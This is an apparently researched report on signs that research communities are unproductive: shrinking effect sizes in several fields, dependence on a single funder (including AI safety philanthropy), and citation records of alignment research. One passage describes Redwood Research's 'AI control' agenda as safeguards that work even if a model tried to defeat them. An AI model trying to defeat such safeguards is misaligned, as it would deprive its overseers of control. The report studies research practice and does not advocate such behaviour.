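Suppose the true effect is 0.2. With 25 people per group, an estimate of 0.2 is not significant, so a team gets a significant result only if its estimate is, by chance, about three times too large or more. If the first teams use 25 people per group, later teams use 200, and journals publish only significant results, the average published effect falls from 0.69 to 0.28 although the true effect has not changed.

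The early results also don't show whether there is any effect. Even if the treatment did nothing, the significant positive estimates from the small studies would average 0.66, almost the same as 0.69.

Statistically significant results exaggerate the true effect more as statistical power falls. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) cites a simulation by Gelman and Carlin of a study with 6% power. The statistically significant results were on average 9.7 times the true effect, and 24% of them pointed in the wrong direction.

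Pietschnig, Siegel and colleagues (2019) suggest in *Effect Declines Are Systematic, Strong, and Ubiquitous* that effects may go on shrinking for years because an inflated first result misleads the people who try to repeat it. Suppose a paper reports a correlation of 0.30 when the true value is 0.19. A careful replicator calculates that 85 participants are enough, but 214 are needed. With 85, the replicator has only about a 41% chance of a significant result, and any significant estimate must be above 0.21, which is also too high. Many of the nonsignificant replications stay unpublished. As researchers learn to expect a smaller effect, they use larger samples, and the estimates gradually approach the true value.

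Publication timing can add to the decline. *Location‐Scale Meta‐Analysis and Meta‐Regression as a Tool to Capture Large‐Scale Changes* describes time-lag bias, in which large, significant effects are published before small ones. The average effect then falls as the studies with smaller effects come out.

### Two ways to test for a decline

The simpler test is a cumulative meta-analysis, which recalculates the combined estimate after each new study. Suppose three studies find effects of 0.70, 0.40 and 0.20, with 25, 50 and 200 people per group. Weighted by sample size, the combined estimate is 0.70 after the first study, 0.50 after the second and 0.28 after the third. The final estimate is still well above the largest study's 0.20 because the average includes the earlier results.

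The other test is a regression of effect size on year:

effect size = a + b × year + error

The regression gives more weight to more precise studies. If the effect is positive, a negative b, the coefficient on year, indicates a decline. Because later studies tend to be larger, researchers often add each study's standard error as a second predictor. If b then becomes zero, the decline came from small studies overestimating the effect rather than from anything else that changed over time.

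A straight line fits poorly when the first study's estimate is far too high and the later estimates agree with each other. It spreads one large drop over many years and may not show it at all. Comparing the first estimate with the combined estimate would reveal the drop, but gives a lot of weight to a single result.

### Declines across science

Fanelli, Costas and Ioannidis looked for declines in effect size in every discipline in *Meta-assessment of bias in science* (2017). They collected 3,042 meta-analyses of at least five studies each, and based their main results on the 1,910 whose effect sizes they could convert to a common scale. For each meta-analysis, they calculated the slope of effect size against order of publication, then combined the slopes.

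The decline was not statistically significant in the main analysis, which corrected for the precision of each study, but it was highly significant in all the checks that used other methods. Most or all of it seemed to come from the earliest studies. Publication order explained only 0.4% of the variation in effect sizes, while the tendency of small studies to report larger effects explained about 27%.

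An observer can therefore learn more from comparing small studies with large ones than from comparing old studies with new ones, and doesn't have to wait ten or twenty years to do it. Larger effects in small studies don't prove bias, because researchers may have good reasons to design a small study so that the effect is as large as possible. Fanelli and colleagues also found that the most prolific senior authors were less likely than others to exaggerate, which is not what one would expect from the model of careless laboratories.

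Pietschnig and colleagues compared 36 combined effects from 22 meta-analyses in the journal *Intelligence*, covering almost 700,000 participants, each with the first study of the same question. They chose intelligence research because its studies are large by the standards of psychology, so they expected declines to be less common there than elsewhere.

| Change from first study to combined estimate | Number of effects | Average change (correlation) | Average power of first study |
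|---|---|---|---|
| Effect shrank | 20 | 0.18 | 49% |
| Effect grew | 10 | 0.08 | 66% |
| Effect changed direction | 6 | 0.26 | 16% |

The first studies were wrong by 0.17 on average, which is nearly as large as a typical effect in research on individual differences (0.19).

The ratio of two declines to one increase is weaker evidence than it seems, because chance produces more declines than increases when the true effect is small. An early estimate can be too high by any amount, but one that is too low by more than the whole effect changes direction and is counted in the third row. The shrinking effects had an average final value of about 0.12, and their first studies had a median of 116 participants. With those numbers and no bias, chance would produce about 18 declines, 14 increases and 4 changes of direction, which isn't very different from the observed 20, 10 and 6. The size of the declines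 is more convincing, since chance would produce an average decline of only about 0.08.

Pietschnig and colleagues also applied eight tests for publication bias and found no more signs of it where effects had shrunk than where they had grown. They attribute the shrinkage mainly to the low power of first studies. But low power alone makes estimates noisy, not too high on average, so some selection must also be involved. The tests may have been too weak to detect it. *Publication bias impacts on effect size, statistical power* notes that with ten studies, the chance of detecting a moderate small-study effect can be as low as 21%.

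In ecology, two groups reached opposite conclusions from the same data. Costello and Fox (2022) ran regressions on 466 meta-analyses with more than 100,000 effect sizes. Only about 5% had a significant trend, roughly what chance would produce if no effect were changing, so they concluded that declines are rare. Yang, Lagisz and Nakagawa, in a comment also titled *Decline effects are rare in ecology*, objected that counting significant results is a poor method when most meta-analyses contain few studies. They estimated that the median meta-analysis had only a 17% chance of detecting a decline.

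Yang and colleagues combined the 466 slopes and found a small but consistent decline of 0.0034 a year on a standardised scale (95% confidence interval 0.0014 to 0.0054), or about 0.03 per decade. A small average decline probably does exist. But only 5% of the trends were significant, and about 17% should have been if declines large enough to be detected 17% of the time were present everywhere. The typical decline is probably smaller than that, and too small to identify an individual field as unproductive.

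*High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable* (Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues, 2023) reported high replicability and no decline in effect sizes. The journal retracted the paper in 2024, so it is no longer usable as evidence that effects persist. According to the retraction notice, quoted in *An own-goal in replication science* (2024), the researchers had not preregistered (publicly recorded in advance) the analyses behind the title's claim, although the paper said they had. They had also chosen outcome measures and analyses after seeing the data.

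### How often the sign would be wrong

These studies give a rough idea of the false-alarm rate. If an observer counts any drop from the first study to the combined estimate as a warning sign, 20 of 36 effects (56%) in intelligence research show it. If productive communities generally show the sign that often and 10% of communities are unproductive, as in the earlier example, seeing the sign raises the probability that a community is unproductive from 10% to only 17%, even if every unproductive community shows it.

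Counting only statistically significant trends would cause far fewer false alarms, about 5% if ecology is typical. But it would miss many real declines, because most questions have too few studies. Both calculations are for a single question, but a community studies many, so an observer would do better to measure what proportion of the community's main effects have shrunk, and by how much.

### Fish behaviour in acidified water

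The oceans become more acidic as they absorb carbon dioxide. In 2009 and 2010, three papers reported that acidification would severely disrupt the behaviour of coral reef fish, for example by making them unable to recognise the smell of predators. The papers appeared in prestigious journals, attracted wide press coverage and led to millions of dollars of further research.

Clements, Sundin and colleagues (2022), in *Meta-analysis reveals an extreme "decline effect" in the impacts of ocean acidification*, combined 91 studies. They measured each effect as the logarithm of the ratio between results for fish in acidified and normal water, ignoring the direction of the difference. The average fell from above 5 in 2009–2010 to below 0.5 after 2015. A value of 5 means that one result is about 150 times the other, and 0.5 means about 1.6 times.

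The researchers checked whether the effect had declined because later studies used less sensitive fish or different tests. The decline remained when they considered only warm-water species, only responses to smell, or only larvae. Of the 15 studies with an average effect above 1, 13 had fewer than 30 fish per treatment.

However, much of the decline came from one group of researchers. When Clements and colleagues removed the 41 studies by the lead investigators of the original papers, the remaining studies, which began in 2012, showed no decline. Other scientists have questioned the validity of the early papers. In this case the shrinking effect was a sign of a problem with particular researchers, which the rest of the field corrected.

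Philip Munday, who worked on some of the early studies, disputes the analysis. In *Reanalysis shows there is not an extreme decline effect* (2022), he attributes the extreme values to the way Clements and colleagues handled zeros, which were more common in the earliest experiments. A ratio with a zero in it has no usable logarithm, so an analyst has to replace the zero with a small number, and the choice of number greatly affects the result. If fish spend 90% of their time near a smell in one condition and 0% in the other, replacing the zero with 1% gives an effect of 4.5, while replacing it with 0.01% gives 9.1.

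Munday also corrected what he considered errors and omissions in the data. In the corrected data, the average effect fell from just under 3 in 2009–2010 to a value "well above zero" in 2018–2019. Clements, Sundin and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Extreme original data yield extreme decline effects* that this is still a large decline. A final value above zero also doesn't prove that an effect exists, because both analyses ignore direction, so random differences between two tanks of fish would also give a positive average.

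The physiologist Esbaugh (2023) takes a middle position in *Recalibrating the significance of the decline effect in fish ocean acidification research*. Esbaugh accepts that opinion in the field has shifted but argues that a decline does not mean the effects are negligible, and thinks what researchers know about the underlying mechanisms justifies further work.

Shrinking effects seem to appear early enough to be a useful sign. Most of the shrinkage was visible within about six years of the first papers, when a funder could still have paid for a large independent replication.

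### Candidate genes for depression

Research on candidate genes for depression declined in a different way, and the community survived it. Border and colleagues (2019) discredited the favourite genes by testing 18 that researchers had each examined in at least ten papers. They ran preregistered analyses on samples of 62,138 to 443,264 people, using several definitions of depression. "There's just nothing there," said Matthew Keller, one of the researchers, in CU Boulder's *Do depression genes exist?* (2019).

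The earlier studies were far too small to detect the effects they tested. The strongest single association in a very large genome-wide study of depression had an odds ratio of 1.044, and reliably detecting an effect of that size takes about 34,000 people. The median sample in studies of gene-environment interactions published between 2000 and 2009 was 345 people. Interactions usually require even larger samples than direct effects.

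There was a clear warning well before 2019. Among those interaction studies, 96% of first reports were significant, compared with only 27% of replication attempts. The non-significant replications had larger samples than the significant ones. An observer could have calculated this decline in the rate of positive results by about 2010 without measuring any effect sizes.

The community kept going partly by changing the question. When the direct effects of the genes failed to replicate, some researchers proposed that the genes mattered only for people who had experienced stress. Others studied different variants of the same genes. Each new question started with small studies and positive results, so a test of that question alone would have found no decline for several years. An observer therefore has to follow the community from one question to the next and count how many of its effects held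 up in later studies.

The case also makes outside interest a less reliable sign of a field's health, because outsiders helped sustain the candidate-gene hypotheses. Keller said geneticists had known for years that the hypotheses were flawed, but that researchers in other fields, including psychology, kept publishing studies based on them.

### Sound fields with shrinking effects

Parenting programmes teach parents to reward good behaviour and avoid reinforcing bad behaviour. *Have parenting programs for disruptive child behavior become less effective?* (Leijten, Melendez‐Torres and colleagues, 2025) combined 244 randomised trials with 28,916 families in 36 countries. The effects shrank during the first decades, then stabilised around 2000. The overall effect size is 0.36, which means a child whose parents took part has about a 60% chance of behaving better than a child from the comparison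 group.

The programmes in this field still work after hundreds of trials, so a funder who closed the field in the 1990s because of its decline effect would have made a mistake.

Better methods don't explain the early decline, which remained when Leijten and colleagues adjusted for them and for other differences between trials. More recent trials were more often preregistered, and more often compared the programme with some other help instead of a waiting list. Preregistration was associated with effects that were smaller by 0.12, and comparison with other help with effects that were smaller by 0.17. Larger samples don't explain the decline either, because the average number of families per trial had not changed significantly. The programmes may have become less useful as parents gained other sources of advice, or the few trials from the early years may have given unreliable estimates.

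Even where better methods clearly reduce effects, they don't explain every decline in a sound field. Not all treatment effects shrink, either. Leijten and colleagues cite earlier research in which the effects of cognitive behavioural therapy fell over time for adult depression and stayed the same for adult anxiety, while the effects of psychotherapy for anxious children and adolescents grew.

Sometimes an effect shrinks because what researchers measure has changed. In Piaget's water-level task, people predict how the water's surface will lie in a tilted container, and males do better on average. *Sex Differences in Piaget’s Water Level Tasks*, a meta-analysis from 2026, found a smaller difference in later publications and among people born more recently. The difference shrank most among adolescents. The researchers suggest that boys and girls now have more similar experiences at school, in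 which case the early studies may have been correct for their time.

Birth year and publication year are closely related, which makes social change hard to separate from bias. Researchers could compare people of different ages within the same large study. If the older people show a larger difference, bias in early publications can't be the whole explanation, although age itself might be.

### Shrinking to zero or to a smaller value

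Pietschnig and colleagues distinguish two kinds of decline. In one, a real effect turns out to be smaller than first reported, as happened with the correlation between brain volume and intelligence. In the other, the effect probably never existed. Their example is the "Mozart effect", the claim that listening to music improves performance on spatial tasks.

Only a decline to zero is good evidence that a line of research was unproductive. If an effect settles at a smaller value that is still large enough to matter, researchers have corrected a mistake and have a result others can use. The slope alone can't distinguish these cases, because a fall from 0.70 to 0.20 and a fall from 0.70 to 0.02 both look steep on a graph.

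An observer should therefore estimate the final value separately, using only later studies that are large and preregistered. This takes a lot of data. A single study with 200 people per group that finds an effect of 0.20 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.00 to 0.40, so the true effect could be negligible or twice as large as the estimate. Five such studies with the same average result would narrow the interval to between 0.11 and 0.29, but would require 2,000 participants.

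Papers by overlapping groups of authors nearly always agree about the direction of an effect, as the research on drugs and genes showed, so a closed community may report a steady effect only because no outsider has checked it. A steady effect is therefore reassuring only if independent teams have had a fair chance to find a decline. A decline is at least evidence that someone is doing better studies or publishing disappointing results.

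### The ganzfeld experiments

Parapsychology's best-known experiments do not show this sign. In a typical ganzfeld experiment, a participant relaxes with halved ping-pong balls over the eyes and steady noise in the ears, while someone in another room looks at a picture or video clip. The participant then tries to pick the target from a set of four. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

Tressoldi and Storm (2024), in *Stage 2 Registered Report*, combined 113 results from 78 studies published between 1974 and 2020. They estimated an average effect size of about 0.08, equivalent to a success rate roughly 7 percentage points above chance. The effect size did not decline over time, with a slope of 0.0012 a year (confidence interval −0.002 to 0.005), and the cumulative estimate had been stable since 1997.

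If telepathy is not real, the effect sizes in this literature should have declined to zero. One reason they didn't may be that selective publication, which usually makes first estimates too large, was weaker here. Most of the studies appeared in specialised journals that accept non-significant results, which probably reduced this bias in the early papers.

A second explanation is a constant bias, which would produce a constant effect. If participants can occasionally pick up clues about the target, or if the procedure for choosing it is not quite random, every generation of studies will be wrong by a similar amount. Rouder and colleagues suggested problems with randomisation, because studies that used computers to choose the target had smaller effects than studies that chose it by hand. Storm and Tressoldi's group replied that this comparison had mixed different kinds of study. Looking for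 a decline can't settle the dispute, because it can reveal only errors that change over time.

The results also varied more over time than a single slope suggests. Earlier meta-analyses reported a success rate of 38% for the studies up to the mid-1980s, then 32% for a series with computer-controlled procedures. The rate was 27% for 30 studies from 1987 to 1997, with an effect size of 0.013. A decline would have looked clear in 1997, but the effect size rose again to 0.14 for studies from 1997 to 2008.

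There are also technical reasons for caution. Tressoldi and Storm emphasise that two statistical methods gave similar answers. But one of them, the Bayesian analysis, started from the assumption that the effect was positive and probably close to 0.1, so its estimate of 0.08 is not surprising. The median effect in the collection was 0.017, close to zero, although Tressoldi and Storm consider the median uninformative because the results vary so much.

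A small effect that persists for decades could therefore reflect either a real phenomenon or an uncorrected flaw. Langmuir's symptoms also raise the question of whether researchers have learned to make the effect larger. Tressoldi and Storm report that participants selected for traits thought to favour success showed almost three times the effect of unselected ones. If so, a preregistered experiment using only selected participants, with critics controlling the randomisation, should produce a clearly larger effect than the average ganzfeld study.

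## Dependence on one funder in grant records and after funding shocks

A research community with a single funder can continue for as long as that funder remains convinced of its value, whatever anyone else thinks of its results. Dependence on one funder is therefore a plausible warning sign, but a single funder can also sustain a good community that everyone else neglects.

### How a sole funder can harm or protect research

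If one foundation pays for a whole community, a few people decide what counts as progress. No other grant committee checks their judgement, and the researchers they fund have a reason not to criticise it. Researchers may also choose projects that fit the foundation's beliefs, and a foundation that has publicly supported a community for ten years may find it embarrassing to stop. Funding can continue after confidence in a field has fallen, since most of the biomedical subfields whose citations collapsed kept receiving new grants.

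A sole funder can also be right to support work that others reject. CIFAR supported neural network research through years when most AI researchers dismissed it. Some work takes longer than a normal grant, and one committed funder can promise ten years of support more easily than a series of committees can.

It also matters why a community has only one funder. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of communities are unproductive, and that a funder supports 60% of the productive communities that apply and 30% of the unproductive ones. If no other funder exists, a community with its support has about a 5% chance of being unproductive. Now suppose five funders judge every community independently and exactly one says yes. The probability of that result is:

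- 5 × 0.3 × 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.36 for an unproductive community
- 5 × 0.6 × 0.4⁴ ≈ 0.08 for a productive community

The chance that the community is unproductive is then about 34%. The community depends entirely on one funder in both cases, but in the second case four others have turned it down. Real funders talk to one another, so four refusals are weaker evidence than this calculation implies. Grant databases list grants but not refusals, so an observer usually can't tell which case applies.

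### Interpreting the Herfindahl index

The Herfindahl index is the sum of the squares of each funder's share of funding. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized funders that would produce the same concentration, so an index of 0.25 is equivalent to four equal funders.

Sometimes two funders turn out to be spending the same donor's money. If their shares are a and b, counting them as one funder raises the index by 2ab, because (a + b)² = a² + b² + 2ab. Combining funders with shares of 50% and 10% adds 0.10, while combining two with 2% each adds less than 0.001. An observer should therefore look for links to the largest funder first.

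### Subfields that lost a leading scientist

A direct test of this sign would follow many fields that lost their main funder for reasons unrelated to the quality of their research. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied a different kind of loss, the death of a dominant scientist. They identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, and 3,076 narrow subfields in which those scientists had recently worked. They matched these with 31,142 subfields of similar scientists who were still alive. They measured how much each subfield changed after its scientist's death, then subtracted the change in the matched subfields over the same years.

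The dead scientists' collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield than they otherwise would have. People who had never worked with the scientist published 8.6% more, which made up for the collaborators' decline within five years. Most of the additional papers came from newcomers who had published little or nothing in the subfield. They worked on its central topics but drew on ideas from outside it. The growth came from papers that cited no earlier work in the subfield.

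The number of outsiders' papers among the most-cited 1% rose by about 38%, while the number in the least-cited quarter did not rise. Evidently, the subfields had room for good work that nobody was doing while the leading scientist was alive.

Control over money does not seem to be the main reason. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 scientists sat on grant review panels at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and only three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders didn't want to challenge a famous figure. The effect was larger in the subfields of the most accomplished scientists.

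Money may matter more after a leading scientist dies and the collaborators remain. Among the subfields of the most-cited scientists, outsiders' papers increased by 19% where collaborators held a below-average share of the subfield's NIH money, and by 9% where they held an above-average share. This difference is consistent with well-funded insiders keeping newcomers out, but it could easily be due to chance. The contrast was sharper for service on grant panels. Outsiders' papers rose by 14% where few or none of the collaborators had served on one, and did not rise in the small group of subfields where more had. Azoulay and colleagues treat these comparisons as correlations, because the subfields may have differed in other ways.

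These results cover the recipients of grants but not the funders. American life scientists get most of their grant money from the NIH, so a sign based only on funder concentration would flag most of academic biomedicine. It would not separate the subfields that newcomers revived from those they avoided. One explanation is that the NIH makes its decisions through many expert panels, so different people can judge applicants to the same funder.

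The study therefore doesn't show that relying on one funder makes a community unproductive. It gives more support to a related measure, how concentrated grants are among recipients. An observer could calculate this with the same formula, using each laboratory's share of the community's money instead of each funder's. Two communities that depend entirely on the NIH would then get different scores if one had 40 funded laboratories and the other had three.

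### Who pays for AI safety research

Philanthropy for AI safety depends heavily on Coefficient Giving, a foundation called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which the grant-making platform Manifund updated on 1 November, estimates how much each of 13 funders gave in 2025 and expects to give in 2026.

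| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | 35 | 64 |
| Seven others | 32 | 138 |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 |
| Coefficient Giving's share | 72% | 54% |
| Herfindahl index | 0.54 | 0.33 |

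The index is equivalent to fewer than two equal funders in 2025 and about three in 2026. One foundation gave 72% in 2025, which accounts for 0.52 of that year's 0.54 (0.72² ≈ 0.52), so the index adds almost nothing to that percentage. Concentration fell in 2026 because other funders increased their giving even faster than Coefficient Giving did.

The fall is less certain than it looks, because many of the figures are best guesses. The expected $1 billion covers all catastrophic risks, not only those from AI. The 2026 grants that Manifund identifies individually or from Coefficient Giving's public lists total about $527 million. Using that figure instead reduces the foundation's share to 38% and the index to 0.21. The true index is probably between 0.21 and 0.33, since those lists are incomplete and the year was not over.

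Hidden links between funders matter less. Moskovitz also provided about $29 million of SFF's main 2026 round and planned to give about $5 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new fund. Adding both sums to Coefficient Giving's total raises the index only from 0.33 to 0.35. Some money also appears twice. For example, Coefficient Giving supports BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that makes its own grants, but BlueDot accounts for less than 1% of the total.

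Treating Longview and Astralis as one funder each, on the other hand, overstates concentration, because Longview mainly advises other donors and Astralis pools money from more than a dozen. But even if their money came from hundreds of people, the index for 2026 would fall by less than 0.02.

Including governments makes a much larger difference. Itemised grants and public programmes for AI safety from 2005 to mid-2026 total about $764 million, of which Open Philanthropy gave $177 million, or 23%. The UK's AI Security Institute accounts for another $159 million. The index for this collection is 0.15, which is what it would be if almost seven funders had given equal amounts.

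But 23% is too low, because the collection omits most of Open Philanthropy's grants. The $409 million that Manifund found for 2025 alone is more than twice the $177 million listed for the whole period. Several of the government figures are also announced budgets, which may differ from what the programmes spend. A fair comparison would need complete grant records for both kinds of funder in the same year.

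Neither count includes what AI companies spend on their own safety research. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, the third annual survey of the field by the consultancy Arb Research, estimates that more than 500 full-time-equivalent staff improve models by optimising their outputs. Most work in the companies' post-training teams. If each cost $500,000 a year (an invented figure) and five companies split the total equally, adding this $250 million to the 2025 table would reduce Coefficient Giving's share from 72% to 50% and the index from 0.54 to 0.28. Some of that work also improves the companies' products, so people can reasonably disagree about how much of it is safety research.

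### Payers and judges

As with the NIH, the number of donors can differ from the number of people who judge applications. SFF distributes money from two donors, Moskovitz and the investor Jaan Tallinn, but 12 part-time recommenders evaluated applications in 2026. About 40 other people can each approve faster grants from a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000. If one of them rejects a researcher, the researcher may still convince another.

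Separate funders can also share evaluators. According to Manifund, the head of the Transformative AI Fund also evaluates applications for Lightcone Commons, and the founder of the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund sits on an advisory board at Schmidt Sciences. An applicant who approaches all four may get fewer than four independent opinions. An observer could measure this overlap by listing the people who recommend grants at each funder and counting how many appear on more than one list.

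The index also doesn't reflect which funder came first. Timaeus, which studies how neural networks develop during training, started in August 2023 with $143,000 from four people distributing money through Manifund. It later merged with an organisation called Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. The first grant was less than a thousandth the size of the second and would barely affect any index, but Timaeus might not have existed without it.

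Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* presents this as a success while asking readers for donations, and Manifund chose the example because it turned out well. The larger grant shows that Timaeus convinced another funder, but it doesn't show whether Timaeus's research works.

### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund, financed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, made AI safety grants worth at least $18.7 million between February and August 2022. FTX went bankrupt that November, the fund stopped, and some grantees had to return money. The research had nothing to do with the bankruptcy, so the loss of funding is a useful natural experiment, much like the sudden death of a scientist.

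Redwood Research, a non-profit laboratory, had received $6.6 million from the fund in July 2022. Open Philanthropy also gave it $10.7 million that year and $5.3 million in 2023. Redwood survived and developed a new agenda called AI control, the search for safeguards that would work even if a model tried to defeat them. By 2025 others had taken it up, and *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists 22 outputs on the subject. In 2026 Coefficient Giving announced a grant to Redwood of more than $70 million over two years.

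Counting only these two funders, Redwood's Herfindahl index was 0.53 in 2022 and 1 in 2023. The index rose because the other funder went bankrupt, and Redwood's most influential work came afterwards, so treating the rise as a warning would have been a false alarm.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit known for its work on agent foundations, depended much less on money linked to FTX. MIRI's *Top Contributors*, a list of its larger donors, includes $132,226 from Alameda Research, the trading firm associated with FTX, which is about 0.3% of the total listed.

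Two organisations with other large donors are poor evidence of what happened to grantees who had no alternative. The field as a whole did not visibly suffer either. The number of papers that used typical AI safety terms rose from 427 in 2022 to 890 in 2023, but OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month that FTX collapsed, and interest in the whole subject surged. FTX was also not the main funder. Open Philanthropy had given $81.7 million to technical AI safety in 2021, so the episode is evidence about what happens when a field loses a secondary source of money.

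Researchers could learn more by recording what share of every grantee's income came from FTX, then comparing the most and least dependent grantees two or three years later. Survival would show only that a grantee could find other money. To judge productivity, they would need to check whether outsiders used the work or confirmed its results. Some of the data are already in Trace, Manifund's database of grants, which uses the Future Fund's archived website as one of its sources.

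Other funders have withdrawn for reasons that reveal little about research quality. The Long-Term Future Fund gave about $5–6 million a year through 2024 but only $1.2 million in 2025, and it closed in August 2026. Its outgoing managers partly blamed institutional difficulties with grants to individuals, companies and policy-related projects. In October 2026 SFF cancelled the rest of a recommended grant because it objected to the recipient's public statements. Whether a community keeps its funder does not by itself show whether the community has succeeded.

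### An index for a single agenda

An index for the whole field can understate how much each agenda depends on one funder. If two agendas of equal size each have a different sole funder, the index is 1 for each agenda but 0.5 for the two combined. Someone deciding whether to join or support an agenda needs the index for that agenda.

No public source directly breaks down funding by research agenda. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* divides the field into about 70 agendas, but its *Methodology* page says the reviewers did not collect funding figures. The previous edition, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, was meant to show funders how much each agenda had already received, but says this "proves to be hard". Trace lists funding amounts but does not sort them by agenda. According to its August 2026 launch post, *Announcing Trace*, users can search by organisation, funder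 or broad cause area. Software assigns most of the cause labels and makes mistakes.

An observer could combine the two sources in four steps:

1. Take the people and organisations that the review lists under an agenda.
2. Find their grants in Trace.
3. Divide the grants of any organisation that works on several agendas, for example by the number of staff on each.
4. Combine funders that spend the same donor's money, then calculate the index.

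The third step involves the most guesswork, because the same people and papers can appear under several agendas in the review. The review's lists also need checking. AE Studio, a company with its own entry, commented that the titles of its three listed outputs did not match any real papers or posts. Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, also paid for the review.

How well this works depends on where an agenda's money comes from.

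| Agenda | Main sources of money | Is a grant-based index useful? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | Foundations and individual donors | Yes, as an approximation |
| Adversarial robustness | Government research agencies, universities and companies | Only for work that depends on grants |
| Mechanistic interpretability | AI companies, investors and foundations | Hardly, because grants are a small part of the total |
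| RLHF | AI companies | No |

Itemised grants for interpretability total only about $1 million to mid-2026, although some broader grants also fund it. Investors put $50 million into one interpretability company, Goodfire. An index calculated from the grants alone would cover about 2% of that combined sum and would leave out the large teams inside AI companies.

Agent foundations is the easiest of the four because few companies pay for it. MIRI's donor list, which covers supporters who gave at least $5,000 and agreed to be named, gives a rough estimate. These supporters have given about $39.8 million over the institute's history, with 40% coming from Open Philanthropy and 14% from the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin. The index is about 0.19, roughly what five equal funders would produce. Counting SFF and Tallinn's personal donations as one funder raises it only to 0.20.

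By this measure, MIRI depended much less on one funder than AI safety philanthropy as a whole did in 2025. But its largest funder, Open Philanthropy, wrote that it had made one grant of $500,000 "despite our strong reservations about MIRI's research". A varied group of donors therefore doesn't show that experts rate the research highly, and a foundation can support a community while criticising it in public.

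MIRI is also an imperfect proxy for the agenda, because it turned from technical research to communications and policy in 2024 and other people who work on agent foundations have their own grants. Some of those grants are missing from public records. Manifund found that the Long-Term Future Fund's database lacks about 123 grants worth $4.9 million, or 14% of the money the fund gave away.

Lifetime totals can also make a community look more independent than it ever was. If one donor pays for everything in the first decade and another gives the same amount in the second, the lifetime index is 0.5, although the community had a single funder every year. Annual figures can make a community look more dependent than it is, because one large grant can dominate them. In 2017, a single grant to OpenAI accounted for $30 million of the $43.2 million that Open Philanthropy gave to technical AI safety.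 Three-year totals are a reasonable compromise.

If an agenda's index is close to 1 on that basis, the next step is to ask its researchers which other funders they approached and what reasons those funders gave for refusing. The answers help distinguish an agenda that four funders rejected after reading the work from one whose researchers never needed to approach them.

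## Citation and venue records of alignment research

No citation database lists which papers belong to an alignment agenda, so an observer has to decide which papers to count before measuring how insular the agenda is. Different reasonable choices give very different answers, and some of the most relevant work never enters the databases.

### Which papers belong to an agenda

A keyword search is the easiest way to draw the boundary. Searches of titles and abstracts on arXiv find these numbers of papers:

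| Search | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF and related methods | 25 | 275 | 1,777 |
| Mechanistic interpretability and related methods | 69 | 125 | 657 |
| AI safety as a whole, each paper counted once | 351 | 890 | 3,813 |

The interpretability search omits the single word "interpretability" because it matches papers from across machine learning, and including it makes the count several times larger.

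Searches for different research agendas return some of the same papers, so adding up their results counts many papers more than once. For example, a paper about constitutional AI, which trains a model on feedback from another model that applies written principles, can match searches for constitutional AI, RLHF and alignment in general.

Keyword searches also miss people who use other terms for their work. The phrase "agent foundations" hardly appears on arXiv before 2024, although MIRI turned to this kind of mathematics in 2013.

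Identifying a research community by keyword also counts people who only use its methods. Engineers throughout the AI industry adopted RLHF, and a keyword search includes every one of them who writes about it in the RLHF community. As the method spreads, more of its citations come from these "members", so its success makes the agenda look more insular. An observer can avoid this by fixing the membership at an early date, for example by counting everyone who had published on RLHF by 2021, plus their later students and co-authors.

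Citations offer another way to find an agenda's papers. CSET's *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* used a map of science that groups papers by citation, and looked for groups with many papers on robustness, interpretability or reward learning. This method can find papers that use unexpected words. But because the groups are built from citations, they will look insular whether or not the researchers in them are, which is another case of incorporation bias. Citation groups are useful for finding candidate papers, which people then have to check.

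Researchers don't agree on what AI safety is. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) examines the simple view that it includes any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, and argues that this view conflicts with how many safety researchers and organisations talk about their field. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) studied peer-reviewed papers and found clusters on topics such as safe reinforcement learning and reliable classification. It describes AI safety as a natural extension of traditional technological safety. An observer who started from those papers would find a branch of engineering rather than the smaller, more distinctive community on alignment forums.

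### Posts and web pages that databases miss

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) cites articles on Anthropic's alignment blog, a Redwood Research blog post, a newsletter and a short note on an online forum. A database that recognises only formal publications would omit these citations. Many of them probably go to other alignment researchers, so omitting them would make the community look more open than it is.

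In *Researching Alignment Research* (2022), an early survey of the whole literature, Kirchner and colleagues collected 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, and 707 arXiv papers, and sorted the research into five clusters. Theoretical work appeared mostly on the forum and applied work mostly on arXiv. A study that leaves out the forum will therefore miss much more of the work on agent foundations than on adversarial robustness.

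They also trained a classifier on the collection, and it found relevant papers they had missed. A classifier can be a useful check on a keyword search, but it learns from its makers' choices about what to include and may overlook work unlike anything in their collection.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) found no peer-reviewed conference devoted exclusively to AI safety, so for *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* they started with 383 papers from an earlier review and added 1,397 from 35 prominent laboratories and other researchers. They excluded blog posts, which usually lack the standard information their analysis needed, and they acknowledge that choosing laboratories by reputation may have biased the sample.

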